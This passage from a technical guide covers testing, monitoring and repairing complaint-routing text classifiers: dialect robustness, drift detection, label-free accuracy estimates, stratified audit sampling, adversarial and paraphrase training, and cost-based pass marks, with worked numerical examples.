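Dialect tests usually rewrite standard text in a dialect, so the content stays fixed. *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (2026) rewrote the same tasks in six groups of Vietnamese dialects. Average performance across ten language models fell by 2.82%, and every model was affected. The rate of harmful flips was 6.54% in the Central dialects, so people from that region were affected more than the average suggests.

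In *Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models*, Mizumoto, Fujita and colleagues (2026) define robustness as a model's score on dialect divided by its score on standard Japanese. This ratio makes models comparable, but a classifier that does poorly on both can still have a high ratio, so complaint testers should report both scores.

Some benchmarks with "dialect" in the name test only whether a model can identify a dialect. *DiaLLM* (2026) uses a test of this kind, in which a model must tell British from American English. It also uses VALUE, which puts standard test questions into African American English and measures the change in performance. Only VALUE resembles a complaint test, because a classifier can recognise a dialect and still mislabel a complaint written in it.

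Rewriting complaints into dialect can also exaggerate the dialect. In *Lost in the Request* (2026), dialect versions of requests lowered the scores of AI email assistants on all three benchmarks, and the model that scored best on standard English was affected in the most conditions. But the researchers deliberately tested a worst case by inserting dialect features at the highest density on record. Most people who write in dialect use some of its features some of the time. A tester can count how often those features occur in the organisation's own complaints and have speakers of the dialect write test versions that use them at the same rate.

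## Detecting a shift after deployment

Complaints that arrive after launch don't have labels, unlike those used for testing. A remedy label may take two months to appear in the record, and perhaps nobody will ever check a product label. Meanwhile, an organisation can monitor the texts and the classifier's outputs, and label a sample to find out whether the classifier still works.

The evidence for monitoring deployed models is thin. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources, 78 of which presented a method or tool. Of those 78, 45 gave no formal evaluation, and only nine evaluated monitoring on a live system.

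### Signals that need no labels

| Signal | What can change it | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of complaints given each label | A campaign, a new product, a new scam | Errors that cancel out |
| Share of words absent from the training complaints | New apps and slang | Familiar words used in new ways |
| Near-duplicates per day | Template letters | Letters that software rewords heavily |
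| The classifier's confidence | Unfamiliar or borderline complaints | Confident errors |
| Distance between embeddings | New subjects | Small groups, which an average hides |
| A second classifier that tells old complaints from new ones | Any consistent difference in wording | Whether the difference matters |

Category shares cost nothing to track but are easy to misread. If a classifier has recall r on a category and wrongly flags a share e of the other complaints, and the category's true share is π, then the classifier flags a share

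q = r · π + e · (1 − π), which gives π = (q − e) / (r − e)

A fraud classifier with a recall of 0.90 that wrongly flags 5% of other complaints will flag 22% of all complaints when fraud is 20% of the intake. If new wording cuts its recall to 0.60, it will flag only 16%. The formula, which still uses a recall of 0.90, then puts fraud at 13% of the intake, although the true share is still 20%. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) describes a method that uses the classifier's probabilities, but that method also assumes that people write each kind of complaint as they did before.

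Unseen terms matter most for systems that depend on keywords. *Evaluation of syndromic algorithms for detecting patients with potentially transmissible infectious diseases* describes a hospital system that extracted medical terms from emergency records with a recall of 85.8%. The system's performance varied with the staff's vocabulary, and the hospital had to keep revising the filters to cover new words and acronyms.

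*Automatically detecting data drift in machine learning classifiers* (2021) compares a classifier's confidence on new data with its confidence from a period when it worked well, both overall and separately for each assigned label. One of its tests is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If confidence is below 0.6 for 10% of old complaints and 18% of new ones, the largest gap is at least 0.08. The figures for each label can mislead, because a complaint that the classifier misses counts under some other label. If a fraud classifier starts missing the harder cases, its average confidence in the complaints it still labels as fraud may rise.

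Tone is a poor substitute for these signals, at least for remedies. Gao and colleagues scored the negativity of 181,316 credit reporting complaints and found that the scores overlapped strongly between complaints that ended in relief and those that didn't.

The choice of periods to compare also matters. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) warns that a badly chosen split can weaken a test. *Concept Drift Adaptation in Text Stream Mining Settings* (2023), a review, cites work that tests detectors on gradual drift, abrupt drift and short-lived anomalies. A monthly average can hide a one-day burst, while comparing each month only with the one before can hide a slow change. For example, Liang and colleagues' estimate of the share of chatbot text in CFPB complaints rose by only about 1.5 percentage points a month in the nine months after ChatGPT's release. It's best to compare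 new complaints both with last month's and with those from a fixed reference period.

### Distance from the centre of a category

A language model can turn a whole narrative into one vector. *LLM-as-classifier* (2025) proposes tracking how far the complaints in each category lie from that category's centre:

S_j(t) = (1 / |D_j(t)|) Σ_d distance(e_d, c_j)

Here D_j(t) is the set of complaints given label j in period t, and the sum runs over each complaint d in that set. The vector of complaint d is e_d, and c_j is the centre of the category, such as the average vector of its reference complaints. A classifier with a fixed list of labels has to give a new kind of complaint the least wrong label, which should raise that category's average distance.

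The average can change very little when a small group of complaints lies far out. If 95% of a category's complaints lie at a distance of 0.30 and a new 5% lie at 0.60, the average rises only to 0.315. A tester could instead measure the share of complaints that lie further out than 99% of the reference complaints did. That share would rise from 1% to about 6%.

*LLM-as-classifier* treats a rising distance as a sign of "conceptual drift", but the formula uses only texts and assigned labels, so it can't show that any correct label has changed. The distance may also rise because people reworded familiar problems. *DetAIL* (2022), which describes a tool for detecting drift in text, identifies distinguishing rephrased text from drifted text as the main technical challenge. Testing more than one representation of the text may help with this. *Detecting covariate drift in text data using document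 embeddings and dimensionality reduction* (2023) applies drift tests to both tf-idf and BERT vectors. If the tf-idf vectors shift but the BERT vectors barely change, people are probably describing the same problems in new words.

### A classifier that tells old complaints from new ones

This method looks for any difference between two periods, including ones that nobody thought to measure.

1. Take 5,000 complaints from the reference period and 5,000 recent ones, with one complaint per template family. Remove the dates, which would give the answer away.
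2. Train a simple model, such as logistic regression on tf-idf, on half of each group to predict which period a complaint comes from.
3. Test it on the other 5,000. If nothing has changed, it should get about 50% right, and chance alone will rarely take it above 51.4%.
4. Read the complaints that the model rates most likely to be new, and the words with the largest weights.

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared several methods of detecting shift and found that statistical tests on the outputs of a trained classifier worked best. Models that separate old data from new were more helpful for describing the shift and judging whether it did harm. A complaints team can judge the harm by labelling a hundred of the complaints that such a model rates most likely to be new, then comparing those labels with the complaint classifier's.

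With enough complaints, the second classifier will detect trivial differences, such as a new sentence that people copy from the form into their narratives. Its accuracy measures how different the complaints from the two periods are, which can be unrelated to how many complaints the first classifier gets wrong.

### Large harmless changes and small harmful ones

The CFPB received 9,793 copies of the Cash App letter in one day, more than half of its average daily intake in 2025. Measures of near-duplicates, category shares and unseen terms would all have jumped. But since a classifier gives nearly all copies the same label, a person could have checked one copy to see whether that label was right. If it was, the classifier's accuracy rose that day. Nobody seems to have published how any classifier labelled the letter.

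Slower changes can be harmless too. *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (2021) found that pretrained models don't necessarily get worse over time on tasks where the right answer doesn't depend on the date, although retraining on recent data still gave the best results. Product labels mostly don't depend on the date, but remedy labels do, since Wang and colleagues found that companies' willingness to pay relief changed over the years. But in the social media tasks in *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models* (2024), every model did worse on later text, even those whose general training text covered the test period.

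A small change can do much more damage. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 complaints a month, and 200 of them report payments to scammers. The classifier usually catches 90% of those 200 complaints. This month, 60 of the 200 name a new payment app, and the classifier catches only 20% of those 60.

recall = (140 × 0.90 + 60 × 0.20) / 200 = 0.69

Recall on scam complaints has fallen by 21 points, but overall accuracy has fallen by only 0.4. The old-against-new classifier probably wouldn't reveal the shift either. About 15 of its 5,000 test complaints would name the app, and recognising all of them would raise its accuracy by 0.15 points, too little to distinguish from chance. The app's name might still appear near the top of the list of new-looking complaints, so the list is worth reading even when the classifier's accuracy is close to 50%.

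### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some methods go further and estimate the classifier's accuracy on new complaints from the texts and its outputs.

The simplest estimate of a classifier's accuracy is its average confidence. If the average is 0.85, the estimate is 85%. This works only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that it's right about 85% of the time when it is 85% confident.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, estimate a classifier's error rate on new, unlabelled texts by setting a threshold on its confidence. They choose the threshold so that the share of labelled reference texts below it equals the error rate on those texts. The estimated error rate on new texts is the share of them below the threshold. Suppose a classifier gets 880 of 1,000 reference complaints right, and 120 of the 1,000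 have a confidence below 0.62. If 170 of the next 1,000 complaints fall below 0.62, the estimated accuracy is 83%.

Another method gives more weight to old complaints that resemble the new ones. If d(x) is the probability, from the old-against-new classifier, that complaint x is new, and both periods supplied equally many complaints, the weight is

w(x) = d(x) / (1 − d(x))

and the estimated accuracy is the weighted share of old complaints that the first classifier labelled correctly. An old complaint with d = 0.75 counts three times, and one with d = 0.25 counts a third.

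If several models trained on the same complaints agree less often than before, they are probably making more mistakes. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that uses disagreement to raise an alarm when a shift harms performance, with few false alarms when it doesn't. The paper tests the monitor on standard benchmarks and a large set of hospital data.

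#### What the estimates assume

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that weighting assumes a given text still has the same correct label. Weighting also needs old complaints that resemble the new ones, so it can't estimate accuracy on complaints about an app that didn't exist before. The threshold method works only if the classifier's confidence is related to its errors in the same way as before. Comparing models' agreement fails if all the models make the same mistakes.

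Garg and colleagues proved that no method can work for every kind of shift. The same change in the texts can come from covariate shift or label shift, and the classifier's accuracy can differ between the two. Someone has to decide which is happening, because the unlabelled texts alone aren't enough to tell.

None of these methods can detect concept shift. Suppose a bank decides that payments made at a scammer's prompting now count as fraud. Complaints about these payments make up 10% of the total, and the classifier had correctly labelled all of them as transfers, so its true accuracy falls from 88% to 78%. The texts and the classifier's outputs haven't changed, so every estimate stays at 88%.

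#### Tests on text

Garg and colleagues tested several methods on DistilBERT, a small transformer, using Amazon reviews and CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. The figures are the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points.

| Method | Amazon reviews | Online comments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average confidence | 8.0 | 16.8 |
| Average confidence after calibration on old data | 2.4 | 11.0 |
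| Disagreement between two models | 17.9 | 16.7 |
| Confidence threshold | 1.6 | 7.1 |

The threshold did best on both, but an error of seven points is larger than many of the falls a complaints team would want to detect. In the researchers' image tests, every method did much worse when the new data contained subgroups that were missing from training. Complaints about a new kind of scam would be a similar case.

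*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) reached a different ranking on its text task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. A method based on how agreement changes between old and new data was off by 0.4% of the true accuracy on one new collection of sentences and 2.1% on another, while the confidence threshold was off by 12.0% and 6.3%. The models' accuracy had hardly dropped on the first collection, so assuming no change would also have done well there.

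The two studies used agreement differently, which may explain part of the conflict. Garg and colleagues treated the rate of disagreement as the error rate. The 2024 study fitted a line to the agreement among many models, and found that this worked reliably only if each model began fine-tuning with a different random final layer. The method was unreliable for pretrained models without fine-tuning, so it may not suit large language models that classify from a prompt. The study advises against using agreement as the only signal.

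A tester who only needs to know whether accuracy has fallen too far can use a test by Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*. They train a small model that uses signals such as confidence to predict whether each label is right, then compare its average prediction on old and new data. The outcome is either "suitable" or "inconclusive", so a classifier does not pass by default. On the online comments, 93.3% of the decisions were correct. However, the "new" comments came from the same distribution as the old ones, so this result is only weak evidence of how the test handles wording that has really changed. On satellite images, which did include shifted data, the test never passed a classifier whose accuracy had dropped by more than three points.

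The test covers only overall accuracy and isn't designed for label shift. Pouget and colleagues also recommend labelling a small sample from time to time to correct the estimates. If the small model's accuracy estimates are one point too high on old complaints and four points too high on new ones, a true drop of five points will appear as a drop of two. A tester who would tolerate a five-point drop should therefore set the limit at two.

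None of these tests used complaints. The estimates may help a team decide which month to examine first, but they mostly concern overall accuracy, not recall in a single category.

### Labelling an audit sample

To measure recall, people have to label a sample of recent complaints without seeing the classifier's output. The number of true cases needed in each period to detect a fall from p₁ to p₂ is roughly

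n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With a two-sided significance level of 5%, z_α is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size, z_β is 0.84. For a fall from 0.90 to 0.85,

n = 7.85 × (0.0900 + 0.1275) / 0.0025 ≈ 683

A slightly more exact formula gives 686, so the tester needs about 690 true cases in each period. If the category is 2% of the intake, a random sample must contain about 34,000 complaints per period to include that many. Labelling them at two minutes each would take more than 1,100 hours. Detecting a fall to 0.80 takes only about 200 true cases, or 10,000 complaints.

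#### Sampling more where the cases are

Stratified sampling divides the complaints into groups and samples some groups more heavily. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) found that this method gives more precise estimates of accuracy than random sampling for the same amount of labelling. For a rare category, the classifier's scores can define the groups.

Suppose a regulator receives a million complaints in a quarter, of which 20,000 belong to the category, and the classifier's recall is 0.90. The regulator has a sample of 13,500 complaints labelled. The sample contains about 270 true cases, in line with the category's 2% share of all complaints.

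| Group | Complaints | Labelled | True cases found | Weight | Estimated true cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier assigned the category | 30,000 | 750 | 450 | 40 | 18,000 |
| Not assigned, but high score | 50,000 | 4,000 | 128 | 12.5 | 1,600 |
| Not assigned, low score | 920,000 | 8,750 | 4 | 105.1 | 421 |

The weight is the number of complaints in the group divided by the number labelled. The estimated recall is

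18,000 / (18,000 + 1,600 + 421) = 0.90

Without the weights, the tester would get 450 / 582 = 0.77, because near misses make up a far larger share of the sample than of the intake. The stratified sample is about as precise as a random sample of 34,000 and takes about 40% as much work.

Most of the labelling goes into the low-scoring group, which yields only four cases. That group is still worth sampling because complaints in new wording are especially likely to be in it. If a new scam added 1,000 missed complaints to the group, the sample would contain about ten more cases. Each case changes the estimated recall by about half a percentage point, so the interval should come from resampling within each group.

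Instead of using groups, a tester can give each complaint its own chance of selection. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes how an online platform does this for rare violations of its rules. If pᵢ is the chance of picking complaint i in one draw, and yᵢ is 1 for a true case and 0 otherwise, the estimated number of true cases is

(1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ / pᵢ

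This is the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator, which requires every complaint to have some chance of selection. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) reports that such sampling is considered more effective than stratification at reducing random error. However, stratification is easier to explain to an auditor, and poorly chosen selection probabilities can give one complaint a very large weight.

The platform supervises a language model that does the labelling. A complaints team could do this too, with people checking part of the sample, but a language model may well mislabel the same new phrases as the classifier. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) presents a way to estimate recall from a small labelled sample and many unlabelled cases, including under covariate shift. It tests the method on simulated data and wine ratings, so a team should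 check it on its own labelled complaints first.

Small organisations can't detect a five-point fall in recall by any of these methods. An ombudsman might label all 1,000 complaints it receives in a year and find only 20 in the category. If the classifier caught 18 of those 20, the 95% interval for its recall would run from about 70% to 97%.

### When the classifier shapes its own record

The labels that staff leave in case records are not a reliable substitute for audits, because staff usually see a complaint only after the classifier has routed it. If a fraud complaint goes to the billing team, someone may resolve it as a billing problem, and the record will not show that the classifier misclassified it.

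Suppose 1,000 fraud complaints arrive each quarter, and staff notice and correct one in five of those that the classifier misses.

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fraud complaints received | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Caught by the classifier | 850 | 700 |
| Missed, then corrected by staff | 30 | 60 |
| Fraud complaints in the record | 880 | 760 |
| True recall | 85% | 70% |
| Recall according to the record | 97% | 92% |

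In the record, recall appears to have fallen by five points when it has fallen by 15. Fraud also appears to have dropped by 14%, which managers might welcome. If the organisation retrains on these labels, the new model will learn to label complaints like the missed ones as billing.

*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) studied image models trained repeatedly on their own labels. When models supplied 80% of the new labels, the bias towards the label "dog" grew by 0.8% over 90 rounds, while accuracy improved by 1.6% because the training set was growing. The increase in bias was small, but a team watching only accuracy would have missed it. It could be larger in a complaint classifier if staff rarely correct the routing.

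A model can also influence the remedy labels used to check it. If staff spend less time on complaints that the model rates as unlikely to deserve relief, they may find fewer reasons to grant it, and the resulting labels will seem to confirm the rating. The product labels in the CFPB's records don't have this problem, because consumers choose them when they file. For other labels, the audit sample should include complaints from every team, and reviewers should see only the original text.

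### What should trigger a review

A team that tests six signals in 20 categories every month runs 1,440 tests a year. At a 5% significance level, about 72 tests will raise an alarm even if nothing changes, and people will soon ignore the alarms. It's better to calculate each signal for past months and set limits that it rarely crosses in ordinary months.

When a signal crosses its limit, someone should read perhaps 50 to 100 of the complaints responsible. The cause is sometimes technical, such as software that has started cutting off long narratives. If the classifier labels the complaints correctly, the team only needs to record the change; otherwise, it should bring the next audit forward. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) describes a method that automates a similar step, requesting labels only when its estimate of performance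 becomes too uncertain. A complaints team shouldn't rely on such requests alone, because concept shift may not change any signal.

An audit should trigger a full review if recall in any category has fallen by more than an amount fixed in advance, or if the data are consistent with a level of recall that the organisation considers unsafe. For urgent complaints, one serious miss is enough, such as a report of a medical emergency that waited a week in the wrong queue.

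Some events warrant a review of the classifier even if no statistic has changed yet. They include a new complaint form, a changed category definition or remedy policy, a product launch, and a new version of the language model behind a prompted classifier. Whoever approves such a change should be required to tell the team that runs the classifier, which may otherwise learn of it only from the next audit.

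## Repairing a classifier and deciding whether to use it

When an audit shows that a classifier misses too many complaints, the team has to find out why before changing anything. If customers have started using new words, training on new labelled complaints should help. If a language model gives different answers to the same text, more training data may not help. If the organisation has redefined a category, some of the old training labels are now wrong, and someone has to correct them first.

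| Repair | Main cost | Test it should improve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining on recent complaints | Labelling | Later complaints |
| Adding paraphrases to the training set | Checking the facts | Fact-preserving rewrites |
| Adversarial training | Accuracy on ordinary complaints | Word substitutions |
| Rewriting every complaint into one style | One extra model call per complaint | Gaps between writing styles |
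| Averaging over several versions | Several extra calls | Flip rate |
| Sending uncertain cases to people | Staff time | Recall of the whole process |

Any of these repairs can improve one result and worsen another, so the team has to rerun all the tests. It also needs new test complaints. If the team found the fault using March's complaints and then trained the classifier on them, it has to test the repair on complaints from April or later.

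### Retraining on recent complaints

The team labels recent complaints, adds them to the training set and retrains the model. A random sample of those complaints may contain very little of the new wording. If 60 of a month's 10,000 complaints name a new payment app, a random sample of 1,000 will include about six.

*Mitigating Temporal-Drift* (2021), a paper on models that find names in tweets, describes retraining on tweets chosen by a score for how well they reflect current trends. One version chooses only from the following year's tweets, and the other from all the years available for training. A complaints team could similarly train a classifier to tell old complaints from new ones, then label those it scores as most likely to be new. The team should also label a random sample, because a training set full of complaints about one app could lead the model to assign that problem to unrelated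 complaints.

A detector can help decide when to retrain. *DetAIL* recommends retraining when drift appears in the texts instead of on a fixed schedule. This saves work in months without drift, but the detector would miss a change in the category definitions.

A transformer can also learn from recent unlabelled complaints. The team trains it to fill in missing words in them, then fine-tunes it on the labelled complaints. *Temporal Adaptation of BERT and Performance on Downstream Document Classification* (2021) adapts BERT to particular periods this way, which takes less computation than pretraining a model from scratch. This training could teach the model that a new name appears where names of payment apps usually appear, but not that the bank now treats some of those payments as fraud. Getting better at filling in missing words also doesn't guarantee better labels.

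Sometimes the old model is too limited for new data to help much. Gao and colleagues tested several models on predicting which of 31,036 CFPB complaints had ended in relief. Always guessing the larger class would be right 51.5% of the time. Logistic regression on tf-idf reached 59.8% accuracy, and FinBERT, a transformer tuned on financial text, reached 77.5%. Both models also used the product, issue and company name. Gao and colleagues split the complaints at random, so their test doesn't measure how much of FinBERT's 18-point advantage would remain on later complaints.

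Retraining can also make a classifier less accurate on categories it handled well. The team should compare the old and new models on the same later complaints, category by category, and keep the old model in case it needs to switch back. Labels from case records need an independent check before the team trains on them, since they may repeat the classifier's mistakes.

### Adding paraphrases to the training set

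To repair the classifier, the team adds reworded versions of the training complaints and gives each the same label as its original. A model trained on "unauthorised payment", "I never agreed to this" and "I didn't OK it" under the same label is less likely to depend on one word.

Language models write paraphrases quickly, but checking them takes time. Priest's auditors reported two rates of material changes, the lower of which was 3.3%. Even at that rate, about 1,650 of 50,000 paraphrases would have a changed fact, and some of those would have the wrong label.

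Training on paraphrases can also teach a model to ignore small differences that matter. If none of the edits in the training set change the label, the model may learn to ignore words like "never". The training set should also include edits that change a relevant fact, each with its new label. The team must test on edits that weren't used in training, and these should come from people or a different language model. Otherwise the team can't tell whether the classifier has learned to handle new wording or only the patterns of one rewriting model.

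Inventing whole complaints is riskier than rewording real ones. Gao and colleagues trained a recurrent network to generate short complaints, each with a label for whether it deserved relief. One complaint labeled as deserving relief reads "credit legitimacy complies infringed primary amounts thought carolina represents inquire". They report that a simulated dataset gave results comparable to those on real narratives, but no person could check the label on a text like that. A classifier could predict the label only by relying on single words, which this repair is meant to prevent. Current language models write far more fluently, but the complaints they invent may still be tidier than real ones.

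No published study seems to measure how much paraphrases help a complaint classifier. A team can find out by training two models, one with the paraphrases and one without, and testing both on later complaints as well as on rewrites.

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the team attacks its own classifier, adds the altered texts to the training set under their original labels and trains again. The gains can be small. When Jin and colleagues did this with film reviews that had fooled BERT, its accuracy under a new TextFooler attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7%.

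Stronger protection can reduce accuracy on ordinary text. *FireBERT* (2020) tested several ways of hardening BERT against TextFooler. Training on altered texts protected the model against a fixed set of attacks and reduced its accuracy on ordinary text only insignificantly. Methods applied at classification time protected it against an attacker who could keep searching for new alterations, but performance on ordinary text fell by 10–20%. If a complaint classifier with 88% accuracy lost a tenth of that accuracy, it would mislabel about 900 more complaints in every 10,000.

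Accuracy on unaltered text doesn't show whether a classifier resists attacks. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks*, altered between 500 and 2,000 news items, added them to a training set of 120,000 and retrained a small neural network. Accuracy on unaltered test items rose as they added more altered ones, and they concluded that the network had become more robust. The experiment shows only that retraining didn't harm ordinary performance.

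Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how many complaints contain such wording. If adversarial training gains g percentage points on altered complaints and loses l points on the others, overall accuracy improves only when the share of altered complaints exceeds

l / (g + l)

With a gain of 30 points and a loss of two, that share is about 6%. Few organisations have reason to think that 6% of their complaints are written to fool the classifier. The calculation changes if a successful attack releases money, because one such error may cost far more than an ordinary one.

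#### Why a gain may not carry over

Suppose the linear classifier from the first worked example learns from altered complaints that "unapproved" and "pilfered" indicate fraud. It still gives a score of zero to "I didn't OK this" and to the name of an app that launches next year, because an attack that takes its synonyms from a thesaurus can't supply words that the thesaurus lacks.

A classifier can also resist one attack and fail another completely. Yang and colleagues attacked a recurrent network that classified film reviews. An attack that ranked words by their influence and took replacements from WordNet succeeded 32% of the time, while TextFooler succeeded every time. The choice of attack also mattered when Singh and colleagues tested the Wells Fargo complaint models. The boosted trees were 86% accurate when tf-idf scores determined which words to replace, but 73% accurate when the model's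 own weights did.

The team should train against some attacks and test against others. *TCAB* (2022) is a collection of more than 1.5 million successful attacks by twelve methods on three classifiers, with human checks of whether the texts kept their labels. A complaints team would do better to follow its example and use a range of methods than to rely on any single attack. The team also has to run each attack afresh on the retrained classifier, because texts altered to fool the old version only show whether the new one has learned those particular texts.

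The human check matters even more in training than in testing. An attack by Yang and colleagues can replace a name with another of the same type, so an altered complaint might name a different bank. Testers can discard such a text, but a model trained on it learns the error.

### Rewriting every complaint into one style

If a classifier responds to how people write, an organisation can have a language model rewrite every complaint in one style before classifying it. Priest tested this on 500 complaints from the main audit, each in the 36 writing styles, making 18,000 texts. GPT-4o-mini rewrote them in plain, neutral, polite language with events in chronological order, under instructions to keep every fact, claim and request, and how certain the writer sounded. GPT-4o-mini and Jev then chose remedies for the rewritten texts.

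In another version of the experiment, GPT-4o-mini produced three rewrites of each text, one plain, one in formal business language and one in simple everyday language. Priest then averaged the results. The table gives the average gaps in steps on the three-step remedy scale.

| System and gap | As written | One style | Three styles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini, college minus high school | +0.031 | +0.002 | +0.003 |
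| GPT-4o-mini, high minus low status | +0.024 | +0.003 | +0.006 |
| GPT-4o-mini, older minus younger | +0.014 | +0.007 | +0.007 |
| Jev, college minus high school | +0.008 | −0.007 | within ±0.001 |
| Jev, older minus younger | +0.015 | −0.012 | within ±0.001 |

One style cut GPT-4o-mini's education gap by 94% and its status gap by 87%. The gaps in awards of money shrank by a smaller proportion, from 0.63 to 0.14 percentage points for education and from 0.80 to 0.42 for status. Both remaining gaps were too small to distinguish from zero.

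The same rewrites reversed two of Jev's gaps. Jev had slightly favoured the older and college-educated styles, and after the rewrites it slightly favoured the younger and high-school ones. An organisation that tested this repair on GPT-4o-mini and then switched to Jev would have introduced a new bias while believing that the repair had worked.

Individual decisions didn't become detectably more stable. The average difference between the remedies that GPT-4o-mini gave to two versions of a complaint fell from 0.147 to 0.138 steps, and the 95% interval for the improvement ran from −0.001 to 0.020. Jev's average difference hardly changed. Priest's explanation is that the rewrite is another paraphrase, so it can reduce the consistent differences between writing styles, but the decision still depends on the rewriting model's wording.

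#### What the rewriting costs

The extra step takes little compute. It used about 390 input tokens and 220 output tokens per complaint, roughly as many as the remedy decision. It also left the systems' response to relevant facts almost unchanged. When Priest repeated the positive controls on rewritten texts, GPT-4o-mini's response was 99% of its original level and Jev's was 102%.

However, standardising the texts did change some facts. At least one of Priest's two auditors flagged a material change in 6.5% of the standardised texts, though both flagged one in only 0.2%. For an organisation with 10,000 complaints a month, 6.5% would be 650 complaints, and staff would have to check the texts to find them.

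The rewritten complaints were also more formal and less emotional. That might not matter for assigning a product label, but distress can be a sign that a customer is vulnerable, and a hospital may need it to judge urgency. Priest recommends using the rewritten text only as input to the automated decision and keeping the original for the record and for anyone who reviews the case.

These results need confirmation. GPT-4o-mini wrote the styled texts, standardised them and made the decisions, so the repair might work less well on what real people write. Priest reran the decisions for 100 complaints on a single day to rule out changes in the model between runs. The sample was too small to confirm the reduction in GPT-4o-mini's gaps, but Jev's reversals appeared again.

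### Averaging over several versions

An organisation can classify several versions of a complaint and take the majority label. If each of three versions has an independent chance p of getting the wrong label, the chance that the majority is wrong is

3p² − 2p³

With p = 0.10, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time, compared with 10% for a single version, but at p = 0.50 both are wrong half the time. Since flips are most common in close cases, averaging helps least where the classifier is least stable. The errors also aren't independent. If a new app is missing from the training data, the classifier may give all three versions of a complaint about it the same wrong label.

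In Priest's results, averaging over three styles reduced the differences in remedy scores between versions by 18% for GPT-4o-mini and 19% for Jev. Part of that reduction is automatic, because an average of three numbers varies less than a single number. With a majority vote, the chance that two versions of a complaint got different decisions about money fell only from 4.1% to 3.6% for GPT-4o-mini, and from 2.3% to 1.9% for Jev. The drop for GPT-4o-mini could be due to chance, and the drop for Jev is borderline statistically significant.

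Averaging Jev's probabilities over all six orders of the remedy options reduced the disagreement even less, from 3.3% to 3.2% on the GPT-4o-mini rewrites. Using three styles requires three rewrites and three decisions, so most organisations could probably spend the money better on having people read the close cases.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

The classifier labels the complaints for which its confidence is high, and staff handle the rest. Suppose that on its own it catches 160 of a month's 200 urgent complaints. The organisation refers the 1,000 complaints with the lowest confidence to staff, and these include 25 of the 40 urgent complaints that the classifier missed. If staff recognise 24 of those 25 and don't overturn any correct urgent label, recall rises from 0.80 to 0.92. Reviewing the 1,000 complaints at two minutes each takes about 33 hours a month.

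The other 15 missed complaints stay missed because the classifier was confident about them. New wording can cause such errors, for example when a customer describes a new scam in words that the classifier associates with billing. The organisation should also have people read a small random sample of confident cases, because otherwise it will not find these errors.

Referral can also affect groups differently. Priest cites earlier research in which leaving out uncertain cases widened differences between groups. Priest simulated referring the 20% most uncertain cases and found no difference between the writing styles, but the test could have missed a small one. The effect may well be larger for people who write romanised Hindi, because language models gave their messages a definite label less often.

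Staff also make mistakes, especially when they can see the classifier's suggestion. Testing should therefore measure the recall of the whole process, and staff should see the suggestion during the test if they will see it in practice.

### Setting a pass mark from the cost of errors

A classifier's pass mark has to be based on the consequences of its errors. An accuracy of 90% might be excellent for sorting complaints by product but unacceptable for finding medical emergencies.

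Suppose an organisation receives 10,000 complaints a month and 200 of them (2%) are urgent. At a recall of 0.90 the classifier misses 20 urgent complaints, and at 0.80 it misses 40. If accuracy on the other complaints stays the same, overall accuracy falls by only 0.2 percentage points, but the number of people whose urgent complaint goes to the wrong queue doubles.

False alarms cost something too. If r is recall, e is the share of non-urgent complaints that the classifier wrongly flags, and C_miss and C_false are the costs of the two errors, then

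monthly cost = 200 × (1 − r) × C_miss + 9,800 × e × C_false

Suppose a repair raises recall from 0.80 to 0.90 and the false-alarm rate from 5% to 8%. With 200 urgent complaints and 9,800 others, it prevents 20 misses and adds 294 false alarms. If each false alarm costs $5 of staff time, the extra ones cost $1,470, so the repair pays for itself when a missed urgent complaint costs more than about $74. The organisation only has to decide whether a miss costs more than that, without estimating the exact cost. It surely does when a customer has no heating or a patient has chest pain.

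The same costs determine when to flag a complaint. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, it should flag any complaint whose probability of being urgent is above

C_false / (C_miss + C_false)

If a false alarm costs $5 and a miss costs $500, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is about 1%. Many teams keep the software's default of 50%, which makes sense only if the two errors cost the same.

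When a harm is hard to express in money, the organisation can instead decide how many misses it will accept. If it receives 200 urgent complaints a month and accepts at most 30 misses, the pass mark for recall is 1 − 30/200 = 0.85. The lower end of the confidence interval should be at least this high, because a poor classifier can score well on a small test by chance. A classifier that catches 180 of 200 labelled urgent complaints has an interval of about 0.85 to 0.93 and just passes. One that catches 176 has a measured recall of 0.88, but its interval starts at 0.83, so the organisation needs more labelled cases before it can decide.

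The decision also depends on how complaints would be handled without the classifier. If staff read complaints in order of arrival and are four days behind, every urgent complaint waits four days. A classifier with a recall of 0.80 would fall below the pass mark but still move 160 of 200 urgent complaints to the front. It would be an improvement as long as the other 40 didn't wait much longer than before. The organisation could use it to move complaints forward while working on a better one, and have staff still read the other complaints within a fixed time.

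### A results table for the reviewer

A reviewer can't judge a classifier from one accuracy figure. The table should have a row for each kind of test and show the pass marks, which the organisation should set before it sees the results. This invented example compares an urgency classifier before and after a repair.

| Test | Measure | Pass mark | Before | After |
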